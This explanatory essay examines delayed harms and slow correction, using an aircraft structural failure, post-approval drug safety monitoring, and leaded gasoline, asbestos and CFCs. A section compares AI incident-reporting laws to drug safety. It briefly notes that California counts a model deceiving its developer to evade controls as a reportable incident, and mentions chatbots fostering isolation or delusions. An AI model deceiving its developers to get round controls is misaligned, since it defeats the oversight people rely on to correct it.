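Boeing's repair manual required mechanics to cut out the scratched skin and cover the area with a metal plate, called a *doubler*, that extended well into the undamaged skin around it. According to the Aviation Safety Council's *In-Flight Breakup Over the Taiwan Strait Northeast of Makung, Penghu Island* (2005), the official Taiwanese report, the mechanics left the scratched skin in place, and the doubler didn't reach far enough beyond the scratches. The FAA's *Boeing 747-200* adds that somebody had tried to sand the scratches out. China Airlines classified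 the repair as minor and so kept few details. There is no record that Boeing's representative, who would have seen the scratches, advised on the permanent repair.

Small cracks started along the scratches, under the edge of the doubler and just outside its last row of rivets. The doubler hid them from outside view and kept the skin from bulging as they grew. Because the cracks started on the outer surface, nobody inside the fuselage could have seen them until they had gone all the way through. High-frequency eddy current testing, which uses electric currents to find cracks near the surface, would not have detected them through the doubler.

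On 25 May 2002, the aircraft took off from Taipei for Hong Kong on about its 21,398th flight. It broke up at 34,900 feet, and all 225 people on board died. One crack had grown to 38 cm and begun to join the smaller ones around it. The Aviation Safety Council calculated that the fuselage could fail under ordinary loads once a continuous crack was about 1.5 metres long. Marks on the metal suggested that the continuous crack had reached at least 1.8 metres before the breakup.

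The airline had two late chances to find the damage. A corrosion inspection of the lower fuselage was due in November 1997, four years after the previous one. But China Airlines' computer system scheduled such inspections by estimating how much each aircraft would fly. This aircraft flew less than expected, so the inspection took place 13 months late. The problem affected 29 inspection items on this aircraft, and neither the airline nor the Taiwanese regulator noticed it in their audits. An on-time inspection might also have missed the crack, since the late one did. Mechanics had also failed to clean the bottom of the fuselage before the first structural inspection in 1998.

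The second chance came in November 2001, when the airline photographed the doubler for a new programme to assess old repairs. The pictures show dark stains around the doubler, but nobody recognised them as a warning. Dirt and cigarette smoke can leave such stains when cabin air leaks through a crack.

The fault dates from May 1980, and the earliest known symptom is the staining in the photographs. The surfacing delay was therefore at most about 21 and a half years, and the detection delay was at least six months. Investigators could not determine when the crack broke through the skin, so the stains may have begun much earlier.

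Correction was much faster once people knew where to look. In early 2003, less than a year after the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to check the tails of 747s for similar repairs. Airlines had 90 days to check aircraft that had made at least 15,000 flights. If they found scratches, they had to remove the doubler and inspect underneath within 1,000 flights or 18 months, whichever came first.

### What the inspection schedule depends on

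Damage tolerance is possible because engineers know how fast a crack will grow under known loads, a crack can be detected long before it becomes dangerous, and airlines have records of each aircraft's flights and repairs and of cracks found in other aircraft of the same type. If any of these is missing, the calculated inspection interval may be worthless.

Corrosion doesn't spread at a predictable rate, so airlines inspect for it at calendar intervals and adjust those intervals based on what they find. Landing gear is made of very strong steel that can break from a crack too small to find reliably, so manufacturers still give many of its parts a safe life and have airlines replace them on schedule.

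On the China Airlines aircraft, the cracking had no detectable stage and there was no reliable repair record. The FAA explains that ordinary maintenance programmes cover the gradual ageing of an aircraft that was sound when it left the factory, not rapid damage after a single event. The repair assessment programme had a similar weakness because its starting date was based mainly on fatigue tests of factory-built structure. The Aviation Safety Council criticised the programme for ignoring differences in repair quality.

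Fleet records also help only if people share them. Before the Aloha accident, Boeing had evaluated the airline's maintenance and noted that its most heavily used 737s had deteriorated. Boeing discussed the results only with Aloha, and the FAA's inspector for the airline had no access to them.

When such information does circulate, lessons from one aircraft's failure can protect many others. After the China Airlines flight 611 accident, airlines discovered that workers had scratched the skins of other aircraft with utility knives while removing old sealant before repainting. The FAA says the industry treated these shallow scratches as a serious danger mainly because of that accident.

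## Drug safety: harms that appear after approval

Medicine has no equivalent of the Paris law. Nobody can calculate from a drug's chemistry how many people it will have harmed in ten years, so companies have to give it to patients and count the harms that follow. Trials long and large enough to reveal every harm would delay useful drugs by decades. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore approve drugs on limited evidence and keep monitoring them afterwards.

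### What a trial can miss

Suppose a drug harms a share *p* of the people who take it. The chance that a trial of *n* patients has no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* equals 3/*n*. This gives the *rule of three*: if no cases appear among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level.

ICH E1, an international guideline that the European Medicines Agency published as *Population Exposure* (1995), covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends testing such a drug on about 1,500 people in total, many of them only briefly.

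| People followed | Length of treatment | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any, including short | 0.2% |
| 600 | 6 months | 0.5% |
| 300 | 6 months | 1% |
| 100 | 1 year | 3% |

If 100 people are followed for a year, a harm that affects 3% of users has a 5% chance of going unseen. A harm that affects 1% has a 37% chance of going unseen, and it would affect 10,000 people if a million then took the drug for a year.

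A rare harm is much harder to find when it appears late. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 within days, there is a 78% chance of seeing at least one case among 1,500 patients. If it appears only in the second half of the first year, it can be seen only in the 100 long-term patients, and the chance falls to 10%. A harm that takes two years to appear has no chance of being seen.

The rule of three also assumes that doctors can recognise a case. They often can't when the drug causes a disease that people also get without it. Suppose 1% of patients would normally have a heart attack within a year and the drug doubles this to 2%. Nobody would notice about two heart attacks instead of one among 100 patients. A trial would need about 2,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

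The guideline justifies its small long-term groups on the grounds that most side effects seem to start within the first few months. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers who mostly run short trials will mostly find early side effects, and the guideline calls the evidence incomplete. It calls for larger or longer trials if animal studies or similar drugs give reason to expect late harm, but this helps only with late harms that someone has already anticipated.

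### How often problems appear after approval

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32%), a new safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a safety announcement or a *boxed warning*, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so in most cases doctors kept prescribing the drug with better information about its risks.

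A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs and to order studies after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compares drugs approved before and after the law, using a sample of 560 approved up to 2019. The FDA acted within five years on 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on within five years, the median time to its first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

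Faster detection would explain the second result, but on its own it should have increased the number of problems found within five years, and that number fell. The later drugs may have been safer, or some slow harms may still be undetected.

### DES: a rare cancer in the next generation

DES, the synthetic hormone in Judith Sindell's lawsuit, came into use in the United States in 1941. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), the FDA approved it for preventing miscarriage in 1947, and advertisements recommended it for all pregnancies. A randomised trial published in 1953 found that it did not prevent miscarriage. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter* explains that doctors overlooked the trial because they widely accepted a theory that miscarriages came from a lack of oestrogen. They kept giving DES to pregnant women until 1971. They could have stopped sooner without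 knowing about the cancer, because a drug with no benefit isn't worth any risk.

Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston treated several young women for clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer they had never seen in patients of that age. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it was related to the illness.

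Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested the idea with eight patients, seven from their own hospital and one from elsewhere (*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, 1971). For each patient, they found four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all 40 mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Sestili, 1977) reports that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES and none of the other 32 had.

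In seven of the eight sets of five women, exactly one mother had taken DES, and each time it was the patient's mother. If DES made no difference, the chance of this would be one in five for each set, or about 1 in 78,000 for all seven.

Such a small study was enough because the disease was so unusual. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that about 1 in 1,000 DES daughters develop it, roughly 40 times the normal rate. Researchers following DES daughters from birth would have had to track about 3,000 of them for about 20 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

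The harm took 15 to 22 years to appear in these patients. The FDA responded within months, telling doctors in the United States in 1971 to stop prescribing DES during pregnancy. Some doctors in Europe continued to prescribe it until 1978.

The cancer was the rarest of the main harms. The National Cancer Institute reports that 33% of DES daughters were infertile, compared with 15% of other women, and that 53% had a premature delivery, compared with 18%. Among 1,000 DES daughters, about one would develop the cancer, and about 180 more would be infertile than among 1,000 other women. But infertility has many causes, and a doctor treating an infertile woman of 30 had no reason to ask what her mother had taken before she was born. Researchers could measure these harms because the cancer had led them to follow DES daughters.

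### Rofecoxib: a common disease

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who take drugs for arthritis. More than 80 million people used it between May 1999 and September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's British data, the average patient who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure after starting rofecoxib was 74, an age at which none of these would surprise a doctor.

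The first strong warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems. But *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* reports that over an average of seven months, 18 patients on rofecoxib had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 4 on naproxen.

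No group in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial's researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does. Naproxen would have had to prevent more than three quarters of heart attacks to account for the whole difference between the groups. Other researchers raised concerns in 2001. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis, based partly on unpublished FDA data from VIGOR, which found that serious events involving blood clots were significantly more common in patients on rofecoxib, but the drug stayed on sale for another two years.

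The APPROVe trial was designed to test whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, but its results ended the argument about the drug's safety. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on a placebo had events such as heart attacks and strokes. Merck then withdrew the drug.

### When did the risk begin?

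In APPROVe, the difference in cardiovascular events between the rofecoxib and placebo groups became statistically significant only after 18 months, as *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* notes. The harm may take that long to start, in which case people who took rofecoxib for only a few months were safe from it. Or the risk may have been higher from the first day, and the difference took 18 months to become significant.

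The trial's overall rates were 1.5 events per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on the placebo. If these rates had applied throughout and nobody had dropped out, there would have been about 10 events on rofecoxib and 5 on the placebo after six months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 18 months the totals would have been about 29 and 15, just enough to be statistically significant. The 18-month mark alone therefore doesn't show whether the harm was delayed or just took that long to prove.

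VIGOR suggests that the risk began earlier, since its patients took the drug for only seven months on average, though at twice the dose. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also found a higher risk well before 18 months. Patients who had taken rofecoxib continuously for three to six months had a 28% higher risk than past users (95% confidence interval 8% to 52%). For those who had taken it for a month or less, the estimated increase was 5% (−9% to 20%). These intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish that the first three months were safe either.

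The answer also affects estimates of how many people the drug harmed. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million additional heart attacks and strokes worldwide, calculated by multiplying 80 million users by the excess in APPROVe, 16 cases per 1,000 patients. But APPROVe's patients averaged about two and a half years in the trial, and many of the 80 million probably took the drug for much less time, so the true number is likely to be lower.

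### Reading reports from doctors and patients

After approval, regulators rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, patients and companies send when they suspect a drug has caused harm. In March 2026 the FDA moved its drug reports to a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also replaces the US database for vaccine reports, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

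A count of reports means little by itself, because the database doesn't show how many people took each drug. Analysts therefore compare the kinds of harm that people report for different drugs, a method called *disproportionality analysis*. Here is an invented example for a new drug.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
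| All other drugs | 2,000 | 498,000 | 500,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports on the new drug and 0.4% of those on other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of 5, high enough for somebody to read the 20 liver failure reports closely. The ratio doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. If a newspaper story about headaches led to another 1,000 headache reports on the new drug, the ratio would fall to 2.5 even though the danger to the liver hadn't changed.

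The method can tolerate some missing reports. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious side effects go unreported. If doctors reported one in ten cases of every kind of harm, the ratio would stay the same, although the smaller numbers would make it less certain. Missing reports distort the ratio when doctors suspect some harms more readily than others. A doctor may report liver failure in a healthy patient of 30 but not think to report a heart attack in a patient of 74. Almost nobody would report a young woman's cancer as a side effect of a drug her mother had taken.

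### Linking treatments to outcomes

Medical records can show who took a drug and what happened to them, even if no one suspected a connection. Through Sentinel, the FDA sends questions to insurers and health-care organisations, which search their own records and return the results. The records include patients who were not harmed, so the FDA can calculate how often a harm occurs. But Americans often change insurers, which can leave a treatment in one insurer's records and a harm that appears years later in another's.

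Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to ask how soon such a system could have detected the harm from rofecoxib. They compared patients who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure with similar rofecoxib users who hadn't. The higher risk became statistically significant using the first three years of data. A second method compared each patient's prescriptions in the three months before the event with the same patient's prescriptions in earlier periods, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. This method needed only two years of data, and rofecoxib was on the market for more than five years.

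The second method may have found the signal partly because rofecoxib was new and its use was presumably growing. A patient was therefore more likely to be taking it in any recent period than in an earlier one, whether or not it caused harm. This could help explain why the estimated overall increase in risk was 83% with the second method and only 18% with the first. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also knew which drug and which harm to look for. A system that screened thousands of combinations of drugs and harms would raise many false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate them.

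When a harm takes decades to appear, researchers need a *registry*, a list of people with a particular disease or exposure whom they can follow. The registry for the cancer linked to DES held 91 cases in 1972 and about 700 by 2014. A separate study has followed more than 21,000 mothers, daughters and sons since 1992. The study can't include everyone who was exposed. Sestili wrote that nobody had accurately determined how many women took DES, and the National Cancer Institute warns that many people will never find out whether they were exposed, because their mothers' doctors have died or the records are lost.

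### Approval before the final result

Delay can hide a drug's lack of benefit as well as its harm. The FDA sometimes approves a drug because it improves a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement, such as tumour size, used in place of a later outcome, such as survival. The surrogate index in online experiments is based on the same reasoning. Under this *accelerated approval*, the company has to run further trials to confirm the benefit while patients are already taking the drug.

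*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* traced 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later gave 33 full approval, 11 left the market, and 8 remained unresolved. Only two of the withdrawals were for safety problems, so the benefit of most of the other withdrawn drugs had presumably not been confirmed. Patients with few other options may reasonably accept this risk, since patients can also die while waiting for survival data.

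The arrangement depends on companies finishing the later studies, and they have less incentive to do so once the drug is on sale. Of the 110 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 88% came with at least one required study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. The requirement gives doctors no new information until the company completes the study.

### What AI incident reporting has copied

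AI governance has mainly borrowed incident reporting from drug safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called adverse event reporting a critical first step towards judging rules by evidence, and cited the American vaccine database as one example.

By 2026, some AI incidents had to be reported by law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. In California, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's definition of a critical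 safety incident also includes cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

| Part of drug safety | Closest equivalent in AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trials before approval | Developers' own tests; no general requirement to follow users for months |
| Mandatory reports from companies | Some serious incidents, under EU and Californian law |
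| Reports from doctors and patients | Public databases that accept reports or collect news stories |
| Linked records of use and outcomes | No established system |
| Registries of exposed people | No established system |
| Studies required after approval | No general requirement |

These reporting duties suit sudden events better than slow ones. A developer can't start a 15-day count when a chatbot's users become more isolated, because that doesn't happen at a single moment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no one has settled how to count the harm when one model affects many people. They also find that no system for reporting near misses is widely used, and that developers may be unable to detect diffuse harms unless the people affected report them. Even for ordinary faults in AI cloud services, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in one study they cite.

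*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling reports from individual users, which would allow something like disproportionality analysis. If 2% of reports on one chatbot described a user cutting off relatives, compared with 0.4% of reports on other chatbots, investigators would have reason to examine that chatbot. But users would first have to suspect the chatbot, and people whose beliefs it has distorted may not.

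Without usage figures, report counts can also point to the wrong product. Suppose chatbot A has 100 million users and 300 reports of severe delusions, while chatbot B has 10 million users and 100 reports. A has three times as many reports, but B has more than three times as many per user. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) argues that accurate monitoring needs better data on exposure and more precise dates for incidents. Without dates, nobody can tell how long a harm took to appear or which version of a model caused it.

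AI developers can track the use of their products better than drug companies can. A drug company seldom knows who takes its pills, but a chatbot's developer can record which version each account used, on which days and for how long. The developer doesn't know what happened to those people afterwards, though hospitals, employers and families do. Linking what they know to the usage records would expose very private information. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users for permission to follow them for several years, including after they stop using the chatbot. The sample would have to be large because the likely harms, such as loneliness or a lost skill, are common and have many other causes, as heart attacks do in old age.

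## Leaded gasoline, asbestos and CFCs: decades between warning and action

For most of the twentieth century, companies could sell an industrial chemical without the regulatory approval that a new drug needs, and the people who breathed it often didn't know. Lead in gasoline, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that once cooled most refrigerators, all did harm that took years or decades to appear. In each case there were two waits. The first, from wide use to good evidence of harm, covers the surfacing, detection and attribution delays. The second, from good evidence to effective action, is the repair delay.

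### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking, which happens when part of the fuel explodes too early. Filling stations began selling leaded gasoline in February 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but nobody knew whether the small amounts in exhaust could hurt anyone.

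In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after breathing fumes from concentrated tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded gasoline. Dozens more fell ill, and New York City banned leaded gasoline. The deaths proved that the additive was dangerous to make, but they were weaker evidence about the danger of exhaust, which contained far less lead and in a different chemical form.

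The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. A committee of experts, given about seven months to study the question, examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and asked for public money to continue the research. The government provided none, and sales resumed in 1926.

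Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, dominated the research for the next forty years from a laboratory funded by Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. He found lead in everyone he tested, even villagers in rural Mexico. He concluded that people naturally take in lead and get rid of it, and that small amounts therefore do no harm. However, he had no uncontaminated people for comparison.

While using lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, the geochemist Clair Patterson noticed that lead from his surroundings kept getting into his samples. In 1965 he used the amounts of lead in rocks, rivers and seawater to estimate how much a person would carry in a world without industry. He concluded that Americans carried about 100 times that amount, so the level Kehoe had taken to be natural was only typical. Four years later, Patterson and two colleagues reported that recent snow in Greenland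 contained about 200 times as much lead as ice from 800 BC.

The American phase-out began partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new cars had from the 1975 model year to reduce other pollutants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also ordered cuts in the lead content of gasoline, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% while the amount used in gasoline fell by about half. Regulators now had a measurement that responded within months, and the EPA cut the limit on lead in gasoline by about 90% in 1985 and 1986. The United States ended sales of leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to do so in July 2021.

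### Asbestos

Factories began to use asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral, on a large scale around 1880. In a report for 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, wrote that asbestos dust looked sharp, jagged and glass-like under a microscope and had injured workers. A year later, a London doctor treated a dying man who said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom.

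The British government did not commission a large study until the late 1920s. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported that 95 of the 363 asbestos workers they examined had *asbestosis*, a scarring of the lungs. Rules on factory dust followed in 1931, but they did not protect people who fitted asbestos in ships and buildings.

Evidence that asbestos causes cancer took longer to emerge. Doctors described individual cases in the 1930s, and in 1955 Richard Doll published a study of 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of a British factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 0.8. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and two colleagues described 33 South African cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs, and linked all but one to asbestos. Some patients had never worked with it but had lived near the mines as children. Mesothelioma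 usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes the fibres.

Britain banned the two most dangerous kinds of asbestos in 1985 and the remaining kind, chrysotile (white asbestos), in 1999. The European Union's ban took full effect in 2005. In the United States, a 1989 EPA rule would have phased out most uses, but a court overturned most of it two years later because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" way to reduce the risk (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, giving some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert.

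In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped the plan within weeks. On 19 November 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the lawsuits against the ban, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*. The court found that none of the industry groups, unions or health organisations had shown a right to sue, so it did not decide whether the ban was lawful. The ban stands, but another panel of the same court had already struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride, which was issued under the same law. Neither that law nor the ban requires owners to remove asbestos already in their buildings.

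### CFCs

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs in 1928, as a replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or could catch fire. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which made them safe to handle but also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which destroy ozone (O₃):

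Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after destroying ozone and can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, so Molina and Rowland had predicted a serious harm before anyone observed it.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew, and by 1987 world production was close to its 1974 level again. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the October ozone layer above their station had thinned by about a third since the 1960s. Molina and Rowland's theory had identified the right cause, but nobody had predicted such a large loss in one place. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as possible errors, and its scientists were still checking them when the British report appeared.

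Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Two weeks later, an expedition released the measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine. Governments then strengthened the treaty several times. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

The atmosphere takes much longer to recover. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole. The UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment was due at the end of 2026, according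 to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026, ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* reported that researchers estimated the hole would recover in the 2070s.

An exemption in the treaty may be causing part of the delay. The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. According to Down To Earth's report on the study, *Repair delayed* (2026), about 3.6% escapes, and this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the emissions would delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, to about 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without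 these emissions, whereas the UN's date is 2040, so the study presumably measures recovery differently, and the seven-year delay is more informative than the date.

### How long each wait lasted

| Substance | Wide use | Good evidence | US ban | End of use worldwide | Use to evidence | Evidence to US ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline (road vehicles) | 1923 | 1965 | 1996 | 2021 | 42 years | 31 years |
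| Asbestos (asbestosis) | About 1880 | 1930 | 2024 | Still in use | 50 years | 94 years |
| Asbestos (mesothelioma) | About 1880 | 1960 | 2024 | Still in use | 80 years | 64 years |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1996 | 2010 | 44 years | 22 years |

The dates for good evidence are open to dispute. Patterson had shown that people carried far too much lead, but not that it made them ill. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests. Counting from that study shortens the second interval for lead to 17 years. For CFCs, a sceptic could count from the discovery of the ozone hole, which shortens the interval to 11 years.

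The dates of the bans also make action look slower than it was. The EPA's 1986 limit removed most of the lead from American gasoline ten years before the ban. American use of asbestos fell by more than 99% between its peak in 1973 and the 2024 rule, largely because sick workers sued and manufacturers turned to other materials.

Even so, the second interval is longer than the first for asbestosis, and the two are similar in length for lead. Better detection alone would have removed only part of the delay.

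### Why action took so long

Mesothelioma takes decades to develop, so the cases doctors see reflect how much asbestos people used long before. Britain recorded 153 deaths from the disease in 1968, when its asbestos use was near its peak, and about 2,500 a year in the 2010s. An official who judged the danger from the 1968 figure would have underestimated it, because that figure was only about 6% of the later annual toll. It was also difficult to link an old man's illness to a job he had left in his twenties.

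Producers controlled much of the evidence. In 1936 a group of American asbestos companies began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on condition that they could approve any publication. By 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, had found tumours in 9 of 11 mice that had breathed asbestos. He thought the experiment had flaws and wanted to repeat it, but he died in 1946. When the laboratory published its results in 1951, the companies had the references to cancer removed, so other scientists couldn't judge the finding or try to reproduce it. The British company whose workers Doll studied also tried to stop him from publishing.

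The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* points out that science can be insufficient, misinterpreted or ignored. All three happened with leaded gasoline. The seven-month study of 1925 was too short, Kehoe misread his own measurements, and officials did not follow the committee's advice to keep investigating.

The burden of proof usually fell on the people who might be harmed. Kehoe held that companies could keep selling leaded gasoline until someone showed that it was dangerous, while his sponsors paid for nearly all the research that could show it. In the 2026 asbestos case, the court required each organisation to prove a concrete and imminent injury, and held that a general claim of increased exposure was not enough. It applied the same standard to industry, but a company can calculate next year's loss from a ban, while a worker who breathes asbestos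 this year may not fall ill until 2060.

By the time the evidence was good, companies had also invested heavily in the harmful product. Car makers had designed engines around leaded gasoline, and refineries had avoided the cost of making better fuel without lead. Some American chlorine plants still used asbestos diaphragms in the 2020s. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*, the chlorine producer Olin had shut down 865,000 tonnes of annual capacity that depended on them, and its chief executive warned in 2022 that a ban would worsen a shortage. Olin had an obvious interest in opposing a ban, but water companies do need chlorine to make drinking water safe. Switching to other diaphragms as the asbestos ones wore out in the 1960s would have been much cheaper.

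### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this pattern in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time they know, other products and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. He called this growing dependence *entrenchment*. Institutions can also come to depend on a technology in this way, and some argue that societies may gradually hand over influence to AI systems.

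If a city had refused leaded gasoline in 1923, drivers would have used slightly worse fuel and a few filling stations would have lost money. By 1965 the same decision would have affected nearly every car in the city. Engines built for high-octane fuel would have knocked, and refineries would have needed years to produce enough of a substitute.

Collingridge thought nobody could foresee most of a technology's effects, even with better forecasts. He therefore recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping alternatives available. Catalytic converters happened to make an alternative to leaded gasoline available by forcing filling stations to stock unleaded, which made the later ban much easier.

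These histories only partly fit the dilemma. Sales of leaded gasoline had already stopped in 1925, so change was easy, and scientists knew enough to name the risk. General Motors had also tested alcohol as an alternative, although a driver would have needed far more of it than of lead. Part of the ignorance in later decades came from the decision not to fund independent research. Change can also cost less than companies expect, as it did with CFCs.

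### Why action on CFCs came sooner

Scientists could measure the ozone layer directly. The British station in Antarctica had done so since 1957, so the loss stood out against decades of earlier readings. Scientists did not have to trace patients' exposure to CFCs or rule out other causes of illness. The loss was also frightening because it suggested that more ultraviolet radiation would reach everyone, including people in the countries that made CFCs.

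A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and revived it when they seemed likely again. The prospect of regulation therefore led to the substitutes that made regulation easier.

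The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for poorer countries to replace equipment. In November 2026, governments agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The office says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

Scientists can also measure the air to check what countries report. In 2018 they found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. At the 2026 meeting, governments discussed a similar gap between reports and measurements for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also covers. But they couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

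Even a good signal can mislead people who look at only one year of data. NOAA (2026), the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, reported that the 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, after a small one in 2025. An unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica had enlarged it. The 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest, and NASA's Paul Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Without decades of measurements and a model of the chemistry, an observer could easily have concluded that the Montreal Protocol had failed.

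Luck also limited the damage from CFCs. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers could have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought the damage might then have been severe and worldwide by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

### Do people remember only the true warnings?

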